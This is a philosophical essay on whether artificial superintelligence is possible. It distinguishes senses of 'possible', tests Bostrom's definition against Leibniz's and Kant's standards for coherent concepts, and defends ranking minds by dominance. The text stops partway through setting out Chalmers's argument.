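# Whether arguments about metaphysical possibility can show that artificial superintelligence is possible

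## The question, and five senses of "possible"

"Superintelligence is possible in principle" is a common first premise in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine, or a collection of machines, that meets this definition. People who accept the premise often conclude that such a system is likely, or that governments ought to prepare for one. How much the premise can support depends on what "possible" means, which "in principle" leaves open.

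Bostrom writes that human brain power is not an eternally fixed constant like the speed of light. He says people can enhance brains, and "in principle" engineers can build machines that process information just as efficiently. This could be read as a claim about physics (no law of nature caps intelligence at the human level) or about engineering (somebody could build the machine), and the two claims require different evidence.

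People often switch between senses of "possible" in ordinary speech. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012), Caesar says he could have left the palace, since the doors were open to him, and Cleopatra answers that he couldn't have, since he had promised to meet her there. Both are right because they use "could" in different senses. Five senses of "possible" matter for superintelligence.

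| Sense | Definition | What "superintelligence is possible" then means |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic possibility | It may be true for all we know | Nobody is in a position to rule superintelligence out |
| Conceptual coherence | The description has a definite content and contains no contradiction, open or hidden | "Superintelligence" describes something, and does so without contradiction |
| Metaphysical possibility | It is a way things could have been, even under other laws of nature | There could have been a superintelligence, perhaps in a universe with different physics |
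| Physical possibility | It is compatible with the actual laws of nature | A superintelligence would break no law of nature |
| Technical feasibility | Some agents could build it with the resources and knowledge they could obtain | Somebody, at some time, could build one |

### What we know and what could be

Nobody has computed the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100, so for all anyone knows it could be any digit from 0 to 9. But the digit follows from the definition of pi, and on the common view mathematical truths are necessary, meaning they could not have been otherwise. If the digit is in fact 4, then it could not have been 7, and a long enough calculation would show that supposing it is 7 leads to a contradiction. Nine of the ten epistemic possibilities are therefore impossible in every other sense in the table.

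Epistemic possibility therefore depends on what somebody knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives the example that, given what we know, it might rain tomorrow. A forecaster with better data may know that it won't. Much cautious writing about AI makes claims of this kind. In *From AGI to ASI*, for example, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that they cannot rule out a further acceleration of AI progress over the next few years. This statement reports a limit on what anyone can now predict. New information could overturn it without any change in what machines can do.

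A stricter version of epistemic possibility gives a different answer about pi. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a proposition as epistemically possible for a person if that person's evidence, together with ideal reasoning (reasoning without cognitive limits), fails to exclude it. An ideal reasoner would calculate the digit, so only one digit is epistemically possible in this sense. The ordinary version fits everyday talk about superintelligence better, because nobody who says "it's possible, for all we know" has worked through every relevant line of thought.

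Conversely, some things that could have happened are not epistemic possibilities. Life could have failed to develop on Earth, for example, but we know that it did develop.

### Coherent, possible, lawful, buildable

A description is coherent if it has a definite content and contains no contradiction, open or hidden. The contradiction in "married bachelor" is obvious, but the one in "the largest prime number" is hidden until one works through Euclid's proof that there is no such number.

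A coherent description may still describe something metaphysically impossible. The standard example is gold with atomic number 78. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whose *Naming and Necessity* (1980) did the most to separate coherence from metaphysical possibility, argued that having atomic number 79 is part of what it is to be gold. A substance with atomic number 78 would be a different substance, even if it were just as yellow and heavy. It took chemistry to discover gold's atomic number, so reasoning alone could not uncover a contradiction in "gold with atomic number 78". On Kripke's view, gold still could not have had that atomic number.

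Philosophers disagree about what this example shows. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson accept only one range of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been), but they hold that a sentence about gold can describe those worlds in two ways. If "gold" picks out the stuff that actually is gold, then there is no possible world where gold has atomic number 78. If it picks out whatever plays gold's role in the world under consideration, then there are some. On their account, the example shows how words refer to things and does not reveal a second kind of possibility. Kripke's more traditional followers think it does reveal a second kind.

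Faster-than-light travel illustrates the difference between physical and metaphysical possibility. It is physically impossible because relativity rules it out. But on the usual view, the laws of nature could have been different and set no such speed limit, so faster-than-light travel is metaphysically possible.

A minority rejects the usual view. Sydney Shoemaker argued that a property's causal powers are essential to it, so nothing could have mass and fail to behave as mass does. On this view, someone who claims to imagine bodies that disobey the law of gravitation has imagined bodies with a different property, which the literature calls "schmass". Defenders of the usual view reply that the absence of schmass from our world is itself a law, so the person has still imagined a breach of the actual laws. If Shoemaker's side is right, metaphysical and physical possibility coincide. I think that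 would make things worse for anyone who hopes to establish the physical possibility of ASI from an armchair, because they would have to know the physics before claiming the metaphysical possibility.

Something can be physically possible without being technically feasible, such as a complete printed list of every possible game of chess. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 such games, while the observable universe holds about 10^80 atoms. The laws of nature do not fix how much matter there is, so a larger universe with the same laws could hold the list, but no agents in our universe could get enough paper to print it.

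Feasibility in this sense is much looser than present ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that one cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. The trip is still feasible in the looser sense, since spacecraft already move several times faster than it would require, and some agents could surely arrange it if they wanted to badly enough. Similarly, a person can hold that ASI is feasible and expect nobody to build one this century, or ever.

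### Which senses entail which

Four of the five senses form a chain:

technical feasibility → physical possibility → metaphysical possibility → conceptual coherence

If some agents could build a thing, then some course of events consistent with the actual laws of nature ends with that thing existing. Every course of events consistent with those laws is a way things could have been. A contradictory description cannot be true of any way things could have been.

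None of the arrows can be reversed. The chess list is physically possible but infeasible, faster-than-light travel is metaphysically possible but physically impossible, and gold with atomic number 78 is coherent but metaphysically impossible. The last two examples rest on the majority views. Shoemaker would accept the middle arrow in both directions, and Chalmers and Jackson would contest the gold example. Epistemic possibility is separate from the chain. The digit of pi may be 7 for all we know, even if it could not have been 7, and Earth could have been lifeless, but we know it is not.

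The direction of the arrows determines what each side in a dispute has to prove. Showing that ASI is feasible would establish the other three kinds of possibility in the chain, and finding a contradiction in the concept would rule out all four. Other results settle less. An argument that ASI is metaphysically possible doesn't show that physics allows it, and an argument that no one could ever assemble the necessary hardware doesn't show that ASI is metaphysically impossible. Two people can therefore seem to contradict each other about whether superintelligence is possible and both be right, as Caesar and Cleopatra were.

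### Definitions of superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" needs to be defined as carefully as "possible". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes Good and then defines three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which Chalmers equates with superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

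Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, begin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the ability of the median human across most cognitive tasks. Their ASI has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all tasks and domains of human activity, which excludes systems such as the Go program AlphaGo that are superhuman in a single domain. The comparison has to specify the humans' tools, because people become more capable as their tools improve and, in the extreme case, could match any ASI by building one and using it. Genewein and colleagues therefore compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

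These definitions do not cover the same machines. Suppose that engineers built a system with the abilities of one good scientist, ran it at a hundred times human speed and set a million copies to work together. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, and this collective might well beat their ten-year panel of experts. But it probably falls short of Chalmers's AI++, because he stipulates that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, and no member of the collective is much more intelligent than the original scientist. An argument that superintelligence is possible in Genewein and colleagues' sense may therefore fail to show that it is possible in Chalmers's. Bostrom's definition, which compares cognitive performance in virtually all domains and does not quantify "greatly", is the most widely used. In this report, "superintelligence"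 has Bostrom's sense unless otherwise noted.

The term also has an unrelated official use in the United States. A September 2026 executive order directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). That includes many systems nobody would call superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

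### Claims that the definitions leave out

Writers often conflate the concept of superintelligence with predictions about it, the best known of which is the intelligence explosion. Good reasoned that a machine better than humans at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so each generation of machines would design a better one. This is a claim about what would follow from the first such machine, not part of the definition of superintelligence, and Chalmers's argument for AI++ makes it a separate premise. Genewein and colleagues treat recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, along with larger versions of existing systems, new technical paradigms and large collectives of AI agents. So superintelligence could be possible even if an explosion is not.

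Consciousness is a separate matter too. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that a system could reproduce human behaviour and still lack a mind. Chalmers disagrees, but sets the dispute aside by defining intelligence by a system's behaviour, meaning the physical outputs it produces or would produce. Someone who agrees with Searle can accept that definition and grant that a machine with no inner life might outperform every human at science or strategy.

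The definitions describe how well a system performs, not whether it is dangerous. Whether it would harm anyone depends on its goals, what people let it do and how well they can control it, and each of these needs a separate argument. The more hopeful predictions need separate arguments too. Genewein and colleagues insist that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and that it might be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate, because physical law and the inherent difficulty of some computations would still constrain it.

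Three questions remain, and each arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes. Is the concept of superintelligence coherent? Is a superintelligence possible, and in which of the stronger senses? What can we infer from that possibility about whether one will exist, or about what people should do now?

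## What a concept must satisfy before its possibility can be debated

The philosopher and mathematician G. W. Leibniz argued in *Meditations on Knowledge, Truth and Ideas* (1684) that the phrase "the fastest motion" describes nothing, even though every word in it is familiar and most people would say they know what it describes. Suppose a wheel turns with the fastest motion possible, and one spoke extends beyond the rim. The tip of the spoke completes each turn in the same time as a nail on the rim but travels round a larger circle, so it moves faster than the nail, whose motion was supposed to be the fastest. For example, on a wheel one metre in radius that turns once a second, the nail moves at about 6.3 metres per second and the tip of a two-metre spoke at about 12.6.

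"Fastest" has to mean "fastest possible" here. Some object may well be moving faster than every other right now, even if somebody could have fitted a longer spoke to some wheel. The argument also requires that a spoke can always be made longer without slowing the wheel. This is false under relativity, because no part of a wheel can reach the speed of light. In our universe, "the fastest physically possible motion" describes the motion of light in a vacuum. So Leibniz found a conflict between the phrase and the assumption, reasonable in 1684, that speed has no upper limit.

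Leibniz also explained why people overlook such conflicts. Someone thinking about a chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand equal sides, uses the words "side", "equal" and "thousand" without going through their meanings, trusting that they could explain them if asked. Leibniz called this blind or symbolic thinking and found it in algebra, arithmetic and almost everywhere else. People need it because nobody can keep every part of a complex notion in mind at once, but it can hide a contradiction. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to cognitive performance, domains of interest and a comparison with humans, and a person can use the word for years without spelling out any of these.

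### Nominal and real definitions

Leibniz came to this problem through an argument for the existence of God that Descartes had revived:

1. Whatever follows from the definition of a thing is true of that thing.
2. God is by definition the most perfect being, and so has every perfection.
3. Existence is a perfection.
4. Therefore God exists.

Leibniz objected that the ontological argument shows only that if God is possible, then God exists. Modern "modal" versions of the argument make that possibility an explicit premise. A contradictory definition can lead to contradictory conclusions, so nobody can safely reason from a definition before checking that it is consistent. A joke known as Perron's paradox is an example. Let N be the largest whole number. If N were greater than 1, then N² would be greater than N, and N would not be the largest. So the largest whole number is 1. Each step follows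 from the one before, but the definition of N is faulty because there is no largest whole number.

Leibniz therefore distinguished two kinds of definition. A nominal definition lists enough marks to tell a thing apart from others, like the tests an assayer uses to recognise gold. A real definition also shows that the thing is possible. Thomas Hobbes had claimed that truths are arbitrary because they depend on definitions, and Leibniz replied that whether a definition is real isn't up to us. People can use the phrase "the fastest motion" however they like, but that won't make such a motion possible.

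By this standard Bostrom's definition is nominal. It might help someone recognise a superintelligence, but it doesn't show that there could be one. Leibniz described two ways to show that a thing is possible. The first is experience, since anything that exists or has existed is possible. The second is analysis, which means breaking the concept into parts that we already know to be possible and compatible with one another. He thought definitions that explain how to produce a thing were especially useful for this, such as defining a circle as the figure that a line sweeps out when it turns about one end.

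It is harder to show that the parts of superintelligence are compatible than to show that each is possible. AlphaGo plays Go better than any human, so superhuman performance in one domain is possible. But a superintelligence would have to outperform humans in virtually all domains, and examples from single domains do not show that one system could do that.

Leibniz tried to supply the missing step in Descartes's argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, he argued that perfections have no parts to analyse, so nobody could demonstrate that two of them conflict, and he concluded that a single being can have them all. His argument works only if analysis would reveal every conflict between perfections.

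### A possible concept and a possible thing

Immanuel Kant denied that a concept's consistency is enough to show that something could fit it. One of his examples in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) is a figure enclosed by two straight lines. He thought that nothing in the concepts of a straight line and of two lines meeting rules out such a figure, but that the nature of space makes it impossible. Later geometry supports his claim about the concept. On a globe, the lines of longitude are the straightest paths available, and any two of them meet at both poles and enclose a region. The concept is therefore consistent, and whether anything fits it depends on the space in question. Kant took Euclid's flat space to be the only one that people could experience.

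Kant's other examples are closer to superintelligence. They are a mental power to perceive the future directly, without inferring it, and a power to share thoughts with people at any distance. Kant found no contradiction in either, but he called them "arbitrary combinations of thoughts" because neither experience nor any known law supports them. He argued that a person who claims they are possible has no grounds for the claim, and that only experience could provide some, but he did not say that they are impossible.

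In his chapter on Descartes's argument, Kant turned this into a general warning. A concept that doesn't contradict itself is possible, but it may still be empty, and the possibility of the thing needs its own proof. He added that Leibniz had come nowhere near proving the possibility of a supreme being.

Leibniz and Kant disagree about how much a consistency proof would show. Leibniz held that a thing is possible if a complete analysis of its notion turns up no contradiction. Kant held that the thing must also agree with the conditions of experience. Few philosophers now tie possibility to experience so closely, but many agree with Kant, on other grounds, that consistency is not enough for possibility. Their usual example of something consistent but impossible is Kripke's gold with atomic number 78.

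How Kant's warning applies to superintelligence depends on what kind of machine one imagines. A machine that reasons better than people extends something familiar, since experience provides many examples of some reasoners outdoing others. A machine that sees next year's events directly, without inferring them, would face the same objection as Kant's clairvoyant, because experience provides no examples of that ability.

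### Claims too indefinite to be false

A phrase may also have too little content to contain a contradiction. Kant suspected this of "absolutely necessary being". The phrase is easy to define in words, as something that cannot fail to exist, but he doubted whether people who used it were "thinking anything at all". He thought they had grown so used to it that they no longer asked whether it was intelligible. If a phrase is empty in this way, people who call the thing possible or impossible are not making a claim.

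In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing called the question "Can machines think?" "too meaningless to deserve discussion". If "machine" and "think" were defined by common usage, an opinion poll could settle the question, which Turing considered absurd. He replaced it with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator and type answers to questions. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, and the man tries to make the interrogator get it wrong. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

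This is still a question about possibility, because Turing asked whether "there are imaginable computers which would do well", not whether the computers of 1950 would. He also made a prediction specific enough to be proved wrong. In about fifty years, he wrote, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning.

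Turing acknowledged problems with the substitution. He wrote that people could not altogether abandon the original question, since they would disagree about whether the game was a fair replacement. He also considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, but lose because it does it so differently from a human. He thought this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play well. Winning the game is therefore evidence that a machine thinks, even though losing proves little.

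The imitation game can't be used to define superintelligence, because it rewards resemblance to humans. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since perfect accuracy would give it away. But a different contest could be used instead, such as one between an ASI and Genewein and colleagues' ten-year panel of experts. Without such a contest, the concept is open to the old complaint that it is meaningless. Ball reports in *Was the Turing test always meaningless* that the AI ethicist Shannon Vallor has dismissed artificial general intelligence on those grounds. Her criticism seems fair when applied to much loose talk about AGI, but less fair when applied to a definition that specifies the opponents, the tools and the time allowed.

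A vague term can still have a meaning. Nobody can say exactly how many centimetres make a person tall, but some people are clearly tall. Bostrom puts no number on "greatly" or "virtually all", so there could be borderline cases of superintelligence. This vagueness does little to weaken the claim that superintelligence is possible, because one clear case would make it true.

### Five conditions

The following list is a synthesis of these arguments. None of the three authors gives it in this form.

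1. The terms of the description have a definite content.
2. If the description compares things, it is clear what is better than what, at which tasks and by which measure.
3. No contradiction follows when somebody fills in the details.
4. Something would count as satisfying the description, and something as failing it.
5. No trivial case satisfies it.

The fourth condition requires a standard for what would count as an example of the concept, but an example doesn't have to exist. People know that a largest number would have to be greater than every other number, even though there is no such number.

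The result depends on which condition a concept fails. If the terms or the comparison have no definite content, or if nothing would count for or against the description, then "this is possible" makes no claim that could be true or false. If the description contains a contradiction, the claim is false. If a trivial case satisfies the description, the claim is true but not worth debating. This last problem affects the US government's new usage, in which "Super Intelligence" covers all AI, so superintelligence is possible because federal agencies already use AI.

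The description "the largest whole number" has definite terms and a definite comparison, but it contains a contradiction, because adding 1 to any whole number gives a larger one. The exact wording matters, since "the largest whole number below 100" is coherent.

If a **perpetual motion machine** is anything that keeps moving forever, a rock drifting through otherwise empty space is a trivial example in principle, since by Newton's first law it never stops. But inventors have wanted a machine that endlessly delivers more energy than it takes in. This description meets all five conditions. Such a machine would violate the conservation of energy, but that is a law of nature, not part of the meaning of "machine". Physicists derive it from the fact that the laws of physics stay the same over time, and on the usual view there could have been a universe whose laws changed. The perpetual motion machine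 is therefore a coherent idea of something physically impossible, and superintelligence could turn out to be the same even if it meets all five conditions.

**An omnipotent being.** If "omnipotent" means able to do anything whatsoever, including making one equal to two, the description is contradictory. Turing noted that even believers admit God can't do that. A common repair defines an omnipotent being as one that can do everything that it is possible for that being to do. But this definition would make McEar omnipotent. McEar is a hypothetical creature that by nature can only scratch its own ear, so it can do everything that it is possible for it to do. Philosophers still disagree about whether some definition between these two avoids both problems.

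**A mind better than any human at everything** is also a contradiction if read literally. Many adults never lose at noughts and crosses, so no mind can lose less often than they do. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" avoids the problem by allowing exceptions. The definition could instead require a mind to be at least as good as any human at everything and better at something.

The definition also needs to make clear who counts as "any human". If the phrase covers only people who have actually lived, using tools that the definition specifies, there is a fixed level for the machine to exceed. There may be no such level if it covers every possible human, including people with brains enhanced without limit.

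### Greater than human and greatest possible

Many people picture superintelligence as a mind that knows everything or that no other mind could surpass. The concept of "the greatest possible intelligence" may be incoherent in the same way as "the fastest motion".

In the *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), Leibniz held that a property counts as a perfection only if it has a highest degree. He thought that knowledge and power meet this condition, because "the greatest knowledge and omnipotence do not involve any impossibility", but that number does not. It is hard to say why knowledge and number should differ. In *Leibniz on the Greatest Number and the Greatest Being*, Nachtomy (2005) considers two explanations, one based on the difference between numbers and beings and the other on two notions of infinity, and finds neither satisfactory.

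Turing's paper can be used to argue against Leibniz. For any digital computer, even one with unlimited memory, there is a yes-or-no question about the behaviour of some machine that the computer will either answer wrongly or never answer. A computer that never gives a wrong answer must therefore leave at least one such question unanswered. Suppose a second computer is identical except that it has the correct answer to that question in storage. It answers everything the first one does and one question more. But it has an unanswered question of its own, so a third computer can improve on it, and so on without end. If we rank error-free computers by the questions they answer, there is no best one, just as there is no largest number. Turing wrote, more loosely, that some person might outdo whatever machine we pick, but that there might also be "other machines cleverer again".

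This does not show that "the greatest possible intelligence" is contradictory. Adding one stored answer hardly makes a computer more intelligent, and a universe with limited matter and energy might limit the series, as the speed of light limits how fast a wheel can turn. There could also be several minds that nothing surpasses, each best at different things. The phrase may describe something, but only if some intelligence could not be surpassed.

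The concept of greater-than-human intelligence can be coherent whether or not a greatest possible intelligence is. Similarly, "a number larger than any that a human has ever written down" is coherent even though there is no largest number. If every intelligence could be surpassed, "greatest possible intelligence" would be contradictory, but it would also follow that human intelligence could be surpassed. If there is a limit, nothing in the meaning of "intelligence" places it at the human level. Bostrom's definition requires neither omniscience nor omnipotence, so a contradiction in either of those concepts would not show that his definition is contradictory.

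Bostrom's concept of superintelligence appears to meet two of the five conditions. It sets a standard that AlphaGo and every individual human fail, and that a machine would meet if it far outperformed the best specialists in mathematics, medicine, law, diplomacy and nearly everything else. It also isn't trivial, because no ordinary person or object qualifies. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the definition, but this is weak evidence that the definition is consistent, because much of our thinking is what Leibniz called blind, meaning that we use words without working through the ideas they stand for.

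We also still have to show that "cognitive performance" has a definite meaning and that the comparison with humans makes sense. One person may be the better poet and another the better mathematician, and there may be no answer to which of them is more intelligent. "Greatly exceeds" requires more than a ranking, because a ranking doesn't measure how far apart two minds are.

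## Whether minds can be ranked as more or less intelligent

If the poet is not more intelligent than the mathematician, nor the mathematician than the poet, it may seem odd that a machine could be more intelligent than both. Several critics have used this thought to argue that the concept of superintelligence is defective. Set out in steps, their argument is:

1. A superintelligence would have more intelligence than humans have.
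2. One thing can have more of a quality than another only if a single scale measures that quality in both.
3. No single scale measures intelligence.
4. Therefore "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning, and "superintelligence" has none either.

If this is right, the concept is not coherent, and there is no point in asking whether physics permits a superintelligence.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly gave a well-known version of the argument against ranking minds in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017. Kelly calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. He compares the usual picture of intelligence to the ladder on which people once ranked animals, with humans at the top. Evolution has no such ladder, since every living species has an equally long line of successful ancestors. Kelly asks how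 eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a gorilla, would rank by intelligence, and finds no evidence for any order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much less intelligent than humans in other ways.

The animal examples support the premise that no single scale measures intelligence, but not the premise that "more intelligent" requires one. Kelly's own predictions count against that second premise. He expects AI systems to exceed humans in many dimensions, but thinks that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction compares a machine with humans across many abilities at once, and it would be neither true nor false if such comparisons were meaningless. Kelly's claim that superhuman AI is a meaningless idea is therefore inconsistent with his claim that it won't happen.

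Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the fullest case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They object to the human level as a benchmark on three grounds. It shifts, since people treated chess as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It is arguably unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody proposes them as the standard. It also favours whatever our species happens to be good at, since humans pick up language easily but reason badly about abstract propositions.

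The concept of general intelligence is also vague. Someone could try to make it precise by listing every type of cognitive task, giving each a weight, and combining a system's scores into one number, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that if Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer.

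A single underlying capacity could rescue the scale, because researchers could measure that capacity and forget about the weights. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. Making sense of a cluttered room takes a great deal of intelligence, for example, but it isn't clear that this ability belongs with solving verbal puzzles. They prefer to define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to weigh all the possible goals and environments. (The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have proposed a mathematical weighting, but it is one choice among many.)

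They do not go on to call superintelligence incoherent. They think AI systems with great but uneven abilities are much more likely than one that outperforms humans in virtually all intellectual tasks. This comparison makes sense only if the description of the second kind of system is meaningful, so they must think it is.

### Comparison without a scale

The argument's premise that "more" requires a single scale is false. Some comparisons don't need one, because every reasonable way of measuring gives the same answer. One mind *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every domain compared and better in at least one. Suppose examiners give a human and two imaginary machines a mark out of 100 in each of five domains.

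| Domain | Human | Even machine | Uneven machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55 | 85 | 95 |
| Medicine | 65 | 80 | 95 |
| Law | 60 | 75 | 90 |
| Negotiation | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Understanding everyday scenes | 80 | 85 | 10 |

The even machine leads the human by 30, 15, 15, 10 and 5 marks. To get an overall score, we multiply each mark by the weight of its domain and add up the results. If the weights are *a* to *e*, the machine's overall lead is

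30*a* + 15*b* + 15*c* + 10*d* + 5*e*

which is positive whenever all the weights are positive. Model X and Model Y may disagree about the size of the lead, but they must agree about who is ahead. More complicated formulas agree too, including ones that punish gross incompetence, as long as a better mark in any domain always improves the overall score. Nobody has to decide how many marks in law are worth one in mathematics.

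The uneven machine has the higher mark in four domains, by an average of 30, but trails by 70 at understanding everyday scenes. If everyday scenes get a weight of *w* and the other four domains share the rest equally, its overall lead is

30(1 − *w*) − 70*w* = 30 − 100*w*

With equal weights, *w* is 0.2 and the machine is 10 marks ahead. If *w* is above 0.3, the human is ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point applies here, since the meaning of "intelligence" doesn't determine whether everyday scenes deserve a fifth of the weight or a third. The two machines can't be ranked against each other either, because each is better at something. Dominance therefore ranks only some pairs of minds, but it can put a machine above every human even if the poet and the mathematician can't be ranked against each other.

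Many ordinary words, like "intelligent", cover many dimensions. "Healthy" depends on the heart, the muscles and bones, freedom from disease and much else. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) argue in *Multidimensional Adjectives* that there are often several acceptable ways to combine these into a judgement of overall health, so it is often vague which of two people is healthier. But if Suzy does better than Bill in every respect, she is healthier whichever way we combine them. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of "democratic", which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and independent courts. A critic who rejects "more intelligent" merely because intelligence has many dimensions would also have to reject "healthier" and "more democratic".

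A theorem about voting provides a more formal version of the same point. Kenneth Arrow proved that when there are at least three candidates, no rule can turn voters' rankings into a complete overall ranking while meeting a few conditions that seem reasonable, such as that no single voter dictates the result. Philosophers have applied this to words like "healthy" by treating each dimension of health as a voter. If the dimensions supply only rankings, with no common unit, then any complete ranking of overall health will break at least one of the conditions. One solution is to let some pairs be incomparable, and to call one person healthier than another only if the first is at least as healthy on every dimension and healthier on at least one. The theorem therefore counts against a single scale of intelligence, but it still allows some minds to be compared without one.

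*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) applies the voting idea to machines. Each environment in which two artificial agents could act counts as a vote that the first is more intelligent, that the second is, or that they are equal. This allows agents to be compared without first giving each one a number. Someone must still choose which groups of environments decide the result when the votes conflict, which is much like choosing weights.

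### Domains and margins

Changing the list of domains can create or remove dominance. Suppose the examiners merge mathematics, medicine, law and everyday scenes into one domain and average the marks. The uneven machine now scores 72.5 and the human 65. The machine also wins at negotiation, so it dominates the human on this shorter list, although it understands everyday scenes as poorly as before. On a longer list that splits law into separate tasks, the even machine might lose its dominance, because a human probably still does better at some minor legal task.

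Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows for a few such failures, but the number of failures depends on how we divide the domains. The uneven machine wins four domains out of five. If the examiners split "understanding everyday scenes" into six domains, such as judging distances and noticing what is out of place, and the machine fails them all, the same machine wins only four out of ten.

The obvious remedy is to agree on what to test before anyone sees the scores, for example the academic subjects and skilled occupations for which people already train. This list favours human concerns, which would be a fault in a general theory of intelligence but matters less here, because the question is whether machines could outdo humans at the things humans do and care about.

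"Greatly" needs separate treatment because dominance ranks minds without measuring how far apart they are. A machine that beat the best specialists by a single mark in every domain would dominate them, but few people would call it superintelligent. Chalmers defines a superintelligence as a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and he acknowledges that such distances depend on the measure. If an argument shows that intelligence will explode on one measure, the same argument will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts his argument to measures that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence reasonably well.

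Another approach is to set a separate margin in each domain. It could be measured in chess by the share of games won, and in research by the time taken to solve a problem, as in Genewein and colleagues' comparison with a panel of experts. A machine would "greatly exceed" humans if it cleared the margin in virtually every domain, and nobody would need to convert a lead in chess into a lead in research. The exceptions would include domains with a ceiling on performance, such as noughts and crosses.

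Different lists of domains and different margins give slightly different concepts of superintelligence. The differences matter a great deal for deciding whether a particular machine qualifies, but much less for the claim that superintelligence is possible, which needs only one clear case. A machine that far outdid the best specialists in every domain on every seriously proposed list would be superintelligent under all these concepts. The one-scale objection gives no reason to think this description is meaningless, though it remains to be shown that something could fit it.

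### Why a single word is useful

Dominance explains how "more intelligent" can be true of a machine, but not why people find it useful to have one word for so many abilities. Scott Alexander offers an explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), where he describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling, gripping and so on. These abilities usually go together, so one word saves us from listing them. "Strength" is a good concept even though there may be no definite answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, if one is the better boxer and the other lifts more.

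Alexander also says that people could fairly call the concept of strength worthless and drop it if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight. He argues that the concept of intelligence does not have this problem when applied to humans. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 would be none. The grip strengths of a person's two hands have a correlation of 0.76.

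Correlations between people's test scores may not carry over to machines. Krakauer (2026) looked for them in the published scores of 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025, in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among eight tests with enough data, every pair was positively correlated. For 19 models with complete scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor (the weighted mix of scores that best separates the models) accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. The figure for humans is typically 40 to 60 per cent.

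Some of this apparently strong support for Alexander probably comes from the way companies develop models. Early models did badly at everything and later ones did well at everything, which would produce correlations even between unrelated skills. Overlapping training data could have the same effect. Krakauer also compared models from similar dates on four of the tests. The single factor's share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 on, when companies began to train models to reason at length before answering. The later group contains only four models, so Krakauer treats the fall as suggestive. If the fall is real, a single word for machines' abilities is becoming less useful. The even machine would still dominate the human if the correlations disappeared altogether.

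*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the concept differently. It notes that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. It argues that something about human brains explains this difference and that "intelligence" is a label for it, much as people had a word for fire long before they understood combustion. It adds that a forest fire burns people whether or not they can define fire.

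The comparison with chimpanzees shows that the word "intelligence" picks out a real difference between species. It shows less about minds beyond the human level, because having a word for whatever separates us from chimpanzees doesn't establish that a mind could have more of it than we do. The forest fire example shows that a machine could be dangerous without fitting anyone's definition. That is a good reason to study the danger before settling on a definition, but it doesn't explain what "superintelligence" means.

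### Chalmers's replacement for intelligence

Chalmers thinks the main argument for an intelligence explosion can do without the concept of intelligence. In its place he puts two capacities. One, G, is self-amplifying, which means that systems with more of it can create systems with more still. The other, H, is something we care about that rises with G. His example of G is programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning. The argument then runs:

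1. G is self-amplifying, starting from humans.
2. A large enough increase in G brings any given level of H.
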